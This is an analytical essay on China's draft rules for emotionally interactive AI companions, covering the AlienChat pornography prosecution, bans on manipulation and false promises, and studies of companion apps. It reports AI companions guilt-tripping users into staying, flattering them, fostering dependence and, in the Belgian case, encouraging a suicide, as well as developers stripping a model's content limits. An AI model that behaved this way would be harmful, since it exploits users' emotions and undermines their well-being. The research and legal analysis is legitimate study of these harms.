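The draft mentioned the core socialist values in two places, and neither was about what an AI character tells its user. Some summaries are too loose and give the impression that the draft ordered characters to uphold these values. *China*, from the German technology site heise, lists the values among the things to which AI must pay attention.

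Article 6 encouraged but did not require providers to build an "application ecosystem" consistent with the values, so a provider could not breach it. Article 10(1) did impose a duty, but it applied to training data. A provider that had used suitable data would have met this duty even if one of its characters later made a cynical remark about patriotism, though the 2023 measures would still have applied to the remark.

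The Article 10(1) duty is also hard to reconcile with Article 10(3), which told providers to make models safer through negative sampling and adversarial training. These methods use examples of bad content or hostile requests to teach a model what to avoid. A dataset of separatist slogans, labelled as answers to reject, does not itself reflect the core socialist values. The two provisions are consistent only if Article 10(1) applies to the training data as a whole and not to every item in it.

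### How the bans apply to private conversation

The State Council wrote its 2000 list of forbidden content for websites, where anybody could see a forbidden page. The 2023 measures extended similar bans to chatbots, including answers that only one person sees. The December 2025 draft then applied them to a product that people treat as a confidant. The usual justification for banning rumours or obscenity is their effect on the public, but in these conversations the user is the only audience.

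Enforcing a ban of this kind also requires a person or program to read the conversations. Article 8 of the draft required providers to have content-management technology and staff suited to their size and users, and Article 9 required them to keep network logs in accordance with the law. China's Constitution protects the privacy of citizens' correspondence, but that is of limited help to users of AI companions because the provider receives every message.

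Article 7 of the draft bound users as well as providers, which English summaries tend to omit. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the bans as a restriction on providers. That description fits the final Measures better, since Article 8 of that version prohibits providers from generating the listed content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services* (2026).

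Under Article 23, a provider that found a "major safety hazard" in a user had to limit that user's access to functions, or suspend or end the service, and then keep records and report to the authorities. The draft didn't define the term, which could cover a user who is planning an attack or one who keeps asking about the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

Chinese law has generally left people alone when they consume forbidden material in private. In 2002, police in Yan'an entered a couple's home because the couple were watching a pornographic film, and later detained the husband. After a public outcry, the police apologised and paid compensation. People who sell such material can be prosecuted, whatever tools they use to make it. *中國首例使用 AI 撰寫色情小說牟利案件* reports that a court in Hubei province sentenced a man to ten months in prison for earning about 20,000 yuan from pornographic novels he had written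 with AI.

As worded, Article 7 went further than this. A user who asked a companion for an obscene story, read it and deleted it would have "used" the service to generate banned content. The CAC would be unlikely to pursue such a person, and the draft's penalties applied only to providers.

### The AlienChat case

The obscenity ban is the only one of these bans that the criminal courts have tested at length in a case involving an AI companion. That case began before the draft existed, and the prosecution relied on the Criminal Law.

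Two developers in Shanghai began work on AlienChat in May 2023 and released it on app stores the next month. Cao (2026) reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that they marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. It ran on a language model from outside China. According to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), a newspaper report that draws on the trial judgment, the app ranked its most popular characters and rewarded their creators. It had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and collected 3.63 million yuan (about US$520,000) in membership fees. In April 2024, after users reported the app, police arrested both developers and the service shut down.

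Investigators picked 150 paying AlienChat users at random and had examiners review 12,495 of their chats. The examiners judged 3,618 (29%) obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. Obscene chat was therefore a normal part of how paying customers used AlienChat, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common it was among the four-fifths of users who paid nothing.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit. One was sentenced to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* cites Article 363 of the Criminal Law, which covers producing and disseminating such materials, as the legal basis. The court found that the defendants had deliberately removed the model's limits on sexual content, and that the model would not otherwise have produced it continuously.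 Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, adds that they reviewed only the characters' background stories, not the conversations. They had also never done a security assessment or filed with the CAC's system, although the court held that, as industry insiders, they knew about the 2023 measures.

The court accepted that the private chats lacked the features of dissemination but held that they did serious social harm. It used the 2023 measures, which make an AI provider responsible as a producer of content, to treat the defendants as the producers of what the model wrote. It also found that the number of obscene items, the membership and the income were all far above the thresholds for a crime. A 2004 judicial interpretation sets those thresholds for online material at, for example, 200 obscene articles or messages, 200 registered members or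 10,000 yuan in fees. These figures suit a website where people upload stories one at a time, whereas a popular chatbot could pass 200 messages in an afternoon.

#### The defence and its critics

Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the defendants, argued that his client had never meant to build a pornographic chatbot and had changed the model's settings to make it livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. According to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, he also said that foreign models of the time were already prone to sexual answers and that the users had steered the conversations. He argued that it was hard to say whom the chats had harmed, since nobody else saw them. Zhou thought a warning or an order to fix the app would have been fairer to a start-up that hadn't built the underlying model.

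The argument about intent looks weak against the court's findings. Investigators concluded that the defendants had adjusted the system to make sexual conversations smoother, and more than nine in ten of the sampled customers had had such conversations. The argument about harm is stronger. In its reported answer, the court relied heavily on the number of chats, which doesn't change the fact that they were private.

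Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, similarly objected that developers provide a tool and at most help users generate pornography, so it is questionable to punish them when the authorities charge none of the users. But the lawyer Xu Hao told China Daily that the chats may appear private but the models and platforms behind them are public. Zhu Wei, of the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that sexual talk stops being a private matter once an uncontrolled, profit-driven platform amplifies it. This seems to me to better explain what the court punished, a business that sold obscene chat to thousands of people. It offers little guidance on a companion that occasionally produces an obscene reply by accident.

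#### The appeal

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court first heard the appeal on 14 January 2026. It adjourned over technical questions, chiefly how far the defendants' changes had caused the obscene output. Zhou had asked for expert witnesses and for experiments to test whether the same settings would necessarily produce such content. The court held a second hearing on 21 May and gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026. It upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing *and disseminating*" obscene materials for profit.

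Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about the right offence from the start. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces the changes for one of the defendants:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain the defendant | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit; illegal use of information networks |
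| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene materials for profit; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene materials for profit |
| Trial court convicts | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Appeal court convicts | Producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit |

The disagreement is about who wrote the chats and whether anyone published them. Calling this "producing" treats the developers as the authors of text that a model wrote at a user's request. "Disseminating" usually suggests an audience, which the trial court had found missing. The appeal court may have decided that delivering obscene text to thousands of customers one at a time is dissemination, or it may have relied on how the app promoted its characters. Neither 刘 nor 扬子晚报 reports the appeal court's reasons.

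This dispute would not have mattered under the draft, because item 2 banned both "generating" and "disseminating" obscene content. A regulator would have needed to show only that the companion produced it. The penalties would also have been far lighter unless prosecutors stepped in, as they did here.

### Later cases in Zhejiang

A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, has since convicted six people over a similar service that sold sexual chat with characters and then matching images. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports fines and prison sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for producing obscene materials for profit. None of the six appealed. The service had generated more than 370,000 still images, and examiners found over 9,000 obscene images in a sample of 12,500. It had earned about 170,000 yuan, less than a twentieth of AlienChat's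 income.

The Yuyao defendants also blamed their users, who chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants kept real control over the output. Elsewhere in the province, police in Jinhua detained eight suspects over obscene pictures of comic characters made to order, in a case announced in April 2026. Cao reports no convictions in that case.

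Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the Yuyao case, accepted part of the argument that had failed in Shanghai. She said courts should distinguish public dissemination from closed interaction, and material generated in bulk from material generated on request. She said they should also give less weight to totals that are high only because AI produces images easily. Under that approach, a provider could still be convicted over private chats but could receive a shorter sentence because they were private.

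## Bans on emotional manipulation, false promises and harm to relationships in the draft

The courts in Shanghai and Yuyao convicted developers partly on the number of obscene messages and images. Items 4 to 6 of Article 7 dealt with harms that depend on what happens to the user, so they can't be counted in the same way. An AI companion could cause these harms without writing anything illegal. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, a law firm's note, places them in the "relationship layer" of AI products. Under its interpretation, regulators could treat some forms of "intimacy design" as unlawful even where the content was legal.

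Items 1 to 3 of the list applied to content, whereas item 4 forbade providing certain promises and services. A user who has a chatbot write a slander has helped to generate banned content, but users don't normally provide a service to anyone, so item 4 mostly concerned companies even though Article 7 also covered "use". A user who builds a character and publishes it for others might be an exception.

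Items 5 and 6 combined a list of methods with a result. The table separates what the provider does, what happens to the user, and the link between the two.

| Ban | Conduct | Harm or result | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promises (item 4) | Making a false promise | A serious effect on the user's behaviour | The promise must "affect" the behaviour |
| Harm to relationships (item 4) | None named | Damage to social relationships | The service must do the damage |
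| Self-harm (item 5) | Encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm, or similar methods | Damage to the user's physical health | The damage must come "through" the conduct |
| Abuse and manipulation (item 5) | Verbal violence, emotional manipulation or similar methods | Damage to the user's dignity and mental health | The damage must come "through" the conduct |
| Bad decisions (item 6) | Algorithmic manipulation, misleading information, "emotional traps" or similar methods | An unreasonable decision by the user | The conduct must "induce" the decision |

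None of these terms had a definition in the CAC's draft. Its definitions article, Article 30, explained only the word "provider".

### False promises

Translators disagree about whether item 4 contains one ban or two. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) splits it into a ban on false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour and a ban on services that damage social relationships. Geopolitechs translates it as a single ban on services that involve such promises or damage relationships. The Chinese allows both readings. Under Mayer Brown's reading, one false promise in one chat could break the rule, while under Geopolitechs' reading a regulator would have to show that false promises were part of the service.

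Some promises are easy to check. If a character tells a user that a paid subscription will stop it from forgetting their conversations, an inspector can buy the subscription and test it. No provider can keep the promise "I'll always be here", and Article 19 of the draft required providers to give notice when they withdrew a feature. "I'll always love you" is harder to assess because whether it is false depends on whether a language model can love anyone, a question that a provincial CAC office would presumably prefer to avoid. A provider could argue that the user knows the character is fictional, but people do rely on things they know to be fictional, and the ban concerned users' behaviour rather than their beliefs.

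Fraud in Chinese civil law requires deliberate deception, so a company could defend itself by showing that nobody intended the model to make a false promise. That defence would have been much weaker under item 4, which didn't mention intent.

Item 4 covered false promises that "seriously" affected behaviour, but its wording did not require the effect to be harmful. For example, an AI companion might falsely promise to visit a user in person if he gave up smoking. If he then gave up, item 4 would literally apply. No sensible official would pursue such a case, which suggests that the drafters meant harmful effects but left readers to infer this.

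### Damage to relationships

The draft's ban on harming relationships did not specify what conduct was prohibited. An AI companion could damage a marriage by telling a man that his wife is unfaithful, or by being more patient than she is. The wording covered both, although most people would call only the first wrongdoing. The final Measures specify the conduct as excessively catering to the user and inducing dependence.

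*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026), an article comparing Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy, recounts an extreme case from Belgium. A man in his thirties killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of frequent conversation with a chatbot on the Chai app. His wife read the logs afterwards. The chatbot had written jealously about the marriage, led him to believe his children were dead, and encouraged his plan to give up his life for the planet. A regulator with those logs could identify both the chatbot's conduct and the relationship it targeted.

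Ordinary cases lack such messages, and the main difficulty is showing that the app caused the harm. 辛艳艳 cites research on Replika users which found that people become attached to a chatbot more easily when they are distressed or short of company. So a user with no friends may have lost them because of the app, or may have installed it because they had already lost them. An investigator would need to know what the user's life was like beforehand to tell which, and the provider has no record of that.

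Item 4 also did not specify how much damage was enough or whose relationships counted, since it referred only to "social relationships" and not the user's own. Article 13 was clearer because it forbade services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or other specific people connected with the user, which a company could comply with without measuring effects on anyone's relationships.

### Suicide and self-harm

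The first half of item 5 is the least controversial of the user-protection bans, and it addresses a harm that had already been reported in China. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 cite media reports from June 2025 that the AI chat app 筑梦岛 (Zhumengdao) had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

Item 5 of the draft was loosely worded. It banned *damaging users' physical health* by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm. On a strict reading, a provider whose AI companion urged a user to cut herself would have complied if she closed the app unharmed. The CAC is very unlikely to have intended this, and the final text avoids the problem by banning the content itself.

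"Encouraging" is fairly clear, but "glorifying" and "hinting" are not. In the Butterfly Lovers, one of China's best-known folk tales, a young woman throws herself into her dead lover's tomb and the two become butterflies. A companion that retells the story admiringly to a healthy adult is passing on the "excellent traditional Chinese culture" that Article 10 called for in training data. The same retelling to a teenager who has just lost a boyfriend could hint at suicide. A filter that checks only the reply could not distinguish the two cases, so the provider would have to consider the user as well.

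### Verbal violence and emotional manipulation

The second half of item 5 protected users' "personal dignity and mental health". China's Civil Code bases a general right on dignity, and a court can find an insult degrading without medical evidence. The draft set no threshold for damage to mental health, which could mean anything from brief distress to clinical depression. It is also unclear whether "and" required both kinds of damage or whether either was enough.

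Chinese courts have some experience with verbal abuse between people. In 2023 a Beijing court sentenced Mou Linhan to three years and two months in prison for abusing his girlfriend, a Peking University student who had died after a suicide attempt. The court relied heavily on the insults he had repeated to her over many months. The case suggests that chat logs can prove abuse if they cover a long enough period. It is less helpful for AI companions, because some users choose a cold or cruel character and enjoy the exchange. Item 5 contained no exception for insults the user had asked for.

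Emotional manipulation is harder still to define, since a companion that comforts a grieving user also changes that person's feelings on purpose. 段, 王, 洪 and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a Han Kun commentary on the final Measures, that the rules target the *improper* manipulation of users through simulated emotion, not emotional expression itself. That is a sensible reading of the draft too, but it still leaves "improper" to be defined. A regulator could ask whether the companion deceived the user, whether it exploited a known weakness, or whether the change in feeling served the company at the user's expense. The draft did not choose among these tests, and they give different answers when a character tells a white lie to cheer someone up.

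### Unreasonable decisions

Item 6 covered the user's choices and named three methods. Misleading information is the most familiar, because consumer and advertising law already deal with it. Algorithmic manipulation might mean the kind of addictive recommendation system that the CAC's 2022 rules forbid, or any model that has learned which replies make people pay. "Emotional trap" had no established legal meaning. The Chinese verb means "setting" a trap, which suggests that a person set it, so a provider might argue that a reply its model generated without anyone planning it was not a trap.

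段 and colleagues give improper spending prompts and investment advice as examples of manipulating decisions. Both involve money, but the draft didn't limit the ban to financial decisions, so it could also cover decisions such as quitting a job, ending a friendship or staying up until three in the morning.

"Unreasonable" is the weakest word in item 6 because officials may disagree about what it covers. If a woman spends 500 yuan on a birthday outfit for her virtual boyfriend, one official may think her foolish, while another may find it no stranger than buying a football shirt. If regulators judged the decision by its content, item 6 would let them police people's tastes. It would be safer to judge the method by asking whether the user would have made the same choice without the deception or pressure. The final Measures narrow the ban by requiring harm to the user's lawful rights and interests,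 whereas the draft required only an unreasonable decision.

### Design goals and effects

Article 9 addressed some of the same harms by barring providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. It also required providers to be able to protect users' mental health, guide users on emotional boundaries and give early warning of dependence.

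To establish a product's goal, an investigator would look for evidence of what its builders intended in planning documents, developers' instructions for the characters, advertising, and the metrics used to award bonuses. The AlienChat court likewise looked at what the developers had deliberately done to their model. A provider could break Article 9 before it had any users, and nobody would have to prove harm.

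Proving that a companion product affected its users requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared without it. Internal emails would be of little help here, but investigators could follow similar people who do and do not use the companion, or compare users who happened to receive different versions.

A companion product can foster dependence without its developers intending it. 辛艳艳 explains that developers train companions on human feedback so that their emotional expression matches what people expect, and add long-term memory to keep the character consistent. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 are more critical of the industry. They describe catering to users as a design choice that companies make to lengthen visits and bring people back more often. But a team that aimed only at retention could still truthfully say that dependence was never its goal.

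The word "goal" in Article 9 covers a company that wants a harmful result, but arguably not one that knowingly lets it happen. China's Criminal Law treats both as intentional. Suppose a company tests two replies to users who are logging off and keeps the one that makes them stay longer. Months later, its data show that the reply has also made some users dependent, but the company keeps using it. If regulators had read Article 9 narrowly, companies could have complied by not recording dependence as a goal.

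### Detection, reminders and exit

Several practical duties supported the bans. Article 11 required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers also had to prepare replies that comforted users whose life, health or property seemed at risk and offered them professional help. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human had to take over the chat.

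Article 16 of the draft required providers to make it obvious that users were talking to an AI. They also had to show a pop-up or similar reminder of this at first use, at each new login and whenever they detected signs of excessive dependence. Article 17 added a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which the user could ignore. Someone who chatted for 110 minutes, took a short break and started again might never see it, because the draft did not specify how long a pause had to be to restart the two-hour count.

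Article 18 applied only to "emotional companionship services", another undefined term, as Singer and Sheehan point out. These services had to provide an easy way to exit, could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, and had to stop promptly when users asked by button or keyword. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, calls this a "right to exit", though the draft created no new way for users to sue over it. 辛艳艳 expects the article to do much to curb "conversational dark patterns", in which chatbots use guilt or the fear of missing out to keep users who are saying goodbye.

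These duties might also have produced the evidence needed to enforce the bans. A provider that repeatedly assesses the same user's dependence over several months holds almost the only record that could show whether the companion made it worse. But the provider also has an incentive to use a weak detector, which would find few dependent users and leave the company with less to explain.

### Monitoring emotions and protecting privacy

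Article 11 required providers to protect users' privacy when assessing their emotions but did not explain how. To find out whether someone is distressed, a provider has to analyse what they write or how they sound. Li Qiangzhi's official commentary, as reported by Geopolitechs, listed privacy first among the industry's three main risks because these services handle people's most intimate emotions and thoughts. The draft addressed the other risks partly by requiring providers to analyse those emotions and thoughts more closely.

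Companies can use the same emotion scores to identify users who need help and to sell them things. Policy Circle's *AI regulation*, an opinion piece that favours the draft, warns that emotion recognition converts "intimate states into monetisable signals". The draft's Articles 14 and 15 restricted the sharing of chat data and its use in training, but neither stopped a company from using a user's current loneliness score to time a sales offer. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to use data only in ways directly related to their stated purpose, and item 6 of the draft's Article 7 would have covered the worst cases.

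董慧娟 and 汪彬 would go further than the CAC. They propose that providers test users' mental state before giving them access to highly immersive features, such as a customised partner, and test them again if their behaviour changes sharply. They recognise that the tests involve sensitive data, that an old diagnosis may mislead, and that users could be labelled by their results. They would therefore ban the use of results for commercial profiling or pricing and let users contest them before a human reviewer. Those limits address misuse, but lonely adults would still have to take a psychological test to talk to a fictional character.

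A provider could reduce the risk by running the detector on the user's phone and sending out only urgent alerts, though it would still have to keep some records for the security assessment. The loss of privacy would probably have been easiest to justify for signs of suicide, where the harm is grave and the response urgent. The case is much weaker for mild dependence among adults, yet Article 11 required the same capability for both.

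### A goodnight conversation

Suppose a man says goodnight to his AI companion at half past eleven. The character replies that the nights are lonely without him and asks him to stay longer. It promises to love him forever, then offers a voice feature, for 30 yuan a month, so that he can fall asleep while it talks. He stays another forty minutes and buys the feature.

The content is lawful. It isn't obscene or defamatory and doesn't endanger the state, so items 1 to 3 don't apply.

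The promise of lasting love might fall under item 4. A regulator could call it false, if only because the company cannot guarantee that the character will exist next year. The plea of loneliness only describes the character's feelings, so it is not a promise. The man spent forty minutes and 30 yuan as a result, which few people would call a serious effect on his behaviour. One late night has not damaged his relationships either.

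Item 5 does not clearly apply, even though it named emotional manipulation. The plea fits that description well enough, since it makes him feel guilty for going to bed. But item 5 also required damage to his dignity and mental health, and he is only tired. The conversation contains no verbal violence or reference to self-harm.

Item 6 fits best. The claim of loneliness is misleading if the software feels nothing, and an offer made right after a plea and a declaration of love looks like an emotional trap. He also made a decision, but it is doubtful that it was unreasonable, because 30 yuan is a small sum and he may like the voice. The decision would be easier to call unreasonable if he had spent 3,000 yuan while earning 5,000 a month.

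Whether the reply breached Article 9 depends on how it came about. If the developers had instructed every character to answer a goodbye with loneliness, that would be good evidence of a goal. If the model had picked up the line from romantic fiction, there might be no goal until the company noticed the line and kept it. Under Article 18, the provider would argue that the exit button worked throughout and that a sad message does not stop anyone from leaving. But the article also covered requests made by keyword, and "goodnight" is an obvious keyword. On that reading, the companion should have let the man go at once. This would be the simplest breach to prove because it requires no evidence about his state of mind.

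If the same thing has happened on two hundred nights, and over that time he has stopped ringing his sister and begun to sleep badly, the relationship and mental-health bans become relevant. Article 11 would also require the provider to step in if it had recognised the dependence.

### The vagueness objection

A company reading items 4 to 6 in January 2026 could not have told which version of the goodnight message was legal. Critics made similar complaints about "emotional interaction", the draft's central concept. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 still find it abstract and vague in the final text. 贾 and 龙 noted that Article 7 was not an exhaustive list and expected the draft to limit providers' freedom over content. A cautious company might respond by making its characters bland, which would also be a loss for the users they comfort. Vague bans also give officials room to treat similar companies differently.

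The usual reply to complaints about vagueness is that Chinese AI rules are meant to start out vague. Singer and Sheehan describe a method in which the CAC writes general duties and leaves definitions and tests to technical committees. TC260 did this within eight months for the equally vague duty to uphold the core socialist values. The rule on labelling AI-generated content and its national standard both took effect on 1 September 2025. TC260 had already called for submissions on a standard for human-like services while the draft was being revised. Singer and Sheehan also note that the method can fail by combining vague rules with overly prescriptive compliance demands.

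Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed three signs of an emotional interaction: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". Any two would bring a conversation under the rules. Engineers could test for all three. But a general-purpose chatbot that detects suicidal distress and answers more gently would meet the first two, so a company might bring its product under the rules by making it safer.

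Standards could define some of the terms in items 4 to 6. TC260 could write several hundred test messages in which a user says goodbye and cap the share of replies that press the user to stay, much as it already caps unnecessary refusals. It could also set the length of a break or list the keywords that must end a session. It cannot test for damage to relationships or unreasonable decisions with a question bank, because these depend on facts outside the chat. A standard would have to rely on proxies, such as hours of use or money spent, which will sometimes be wrong about the person.

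Enforcement would have to settle the details. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, an analysis of the final Measures, describes this as a familiar pattern in Chinese technology policy, in which details emerge later through platforms' adjustments, signals from regulators and the discretion of enforcers. It also observes that comfort that is harmless for one person can make another dependent. Case-by-case judgement suits that problem better than a fixed list of phrases, because a model could express sadness in words that aren't on the list. However, other companies learn little from individual cases unless the authorities publish their reasons.

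The penalties also affected how much the vagueness mattered. The draft's own penalties normally began with a warning, so a company that misjudged what counted as an "emotional trap" and broke no other law would have learned what the term meant before facing a heavy penalty. The fines in the final Measures make the same mistake more expensive.

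## What studies have measured about manipulation and dependence

The goodnight conversation is fictional, but companion apps send similar messages. Researchers have measured how often some apps send them, as well as flattery and emotional dependence. They have barely studied false promises, and they know less about damage to relationships than item 4 of the draft seems to assume. Most of the experiments studied American or British adults.

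### Pleas to stay

In the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell. No actual user wrote the 1,200 messages that the abstract calls "real farewells", though the apps' replies were real.

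Two coders marked a reply as manipulative if it complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to be hurt, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described holding the user back. Across the five ordinary commercial apps, 37.4% of replies met this test. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie (which belongs to the Chinese company MiniMax), 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies.

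These figures don't show how often companions in China break the rules. All six apps were on Google's app store, which doesn't operate in mainland China. The coders also defined manipulation much more broadly than item 5, which required harm to the user. About a third of the manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, which many people would accept from a friend. In three sets of chat logs, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though they did so more often in long ones.

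To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
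| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write more after all five. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving.

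The effect is real but small, at least in people who have just met the chatbot and are being paid to talk to it. Part of it may also come from how conversations work, since someone who is told there is one more thing has to write back to hear it, while a wish for a peaceful day ends the conversation. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the mention of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how such messages affect adolescents, or people who get them every night.

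In the last experiment, 1,137 people each saw a single goodbye and one of the replies. Replies in which the chatbot begged or grabbed the user's arm made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply did neither, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. It was also the tactic that kept people on the app longest, so a regulator that relied on complaints would receive the fewest complaints about it.

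The study did not trace where these lines came from, so it can't establish a "design goal" under Article 9 of the draft, though Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave.

### Flattery

The final Measures restrict excessive catering to users, though the draft did not mention flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models, including China's Qwen and DeepSeek, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test, described in an earlier version (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

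In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical version of a chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it flattering.

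Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing how a chatbot could damage a relationship, but it measured only what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they apologised. The comparison with human advice also reflects American norms, and the models were general assistants, not companions.

### Dependence

The best-known trial of dependence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, which covered distress at separation from the chatbot and feeling a need for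 it.

In these results, a more human-like chatbot did not consistently create more dependence. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less dependent than those with text, although this advantage faded with heavier use. People who discussed personal topics were also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, but slightly lonelier.

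This is weak evidence, because the differences were small and average dependence after the first week was only 1.45. The adjustment for time is also a problem, because people using the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and those using text for 4.4. If the voice increases dependence by making people talk longer, the adjustment hides part of its effect.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of design more directly by adjusting one model's internal activity to make five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks of short weekday chats. The warmer versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder versions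 did, and raised their wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount.

In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The researchers treated wanting the AI more while liking it less as a sign of developing dependency, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. They estimated one extra case of the pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. For people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate was one for every 11.

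This is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment, which Fang and colleagues' trial couldn't establish so clearly. It isn't evidence of clinical addiction, because the pattern comes from participants' ratings rather than diagnoses. The two trials also had different results for emotional conversation, which increased reliance in the British one. These results may not conflict, because the trials compared emotional conversation with different things, and Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the AI's advice as reliance.

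People became most attached at a moderate level of warmth, and the most eager version put them off. The median model released in 2025 was a little below that level. A TC260 standard that covered only extravagant declarations of love would miss the moderately warm style that people become most attached to.

A smaller trial gives some reason to be cautious about calling companion use an "addiction". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. It reports that four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

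### Who benefits

AI companions can make people feel better, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also led by De Freitas, found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Feeling heard seems to explain much of the benefit.

A two-week trial published in 2026 found no such relief. According to the University of British Columbia news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-year students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than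 the journal did.

These findings are compatible if the relief is mostly short-lived. The British trial also suggests this. The warmer versions improved people's mood after a chat, but this effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, those versions had no detectable effect, good or bad, on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

It is less clear who benefits most from companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Lonely people may have the most to gain and lose from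 companions, or the two studies may have reached different kinds of lonely people.

Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, suggests that companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly, than to students, who have plenty of others to talk to. That is plausible, and Article 6 of the draft encouraged this use, but none of these trials tested it.

### Heavy use and loneliness

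In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers set only a daily minimum and did not assign any time beyond it, so this result does not establish that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or something else could cause both. For example, someone who loses a job during the study may become lonelier and have more free time to chat.

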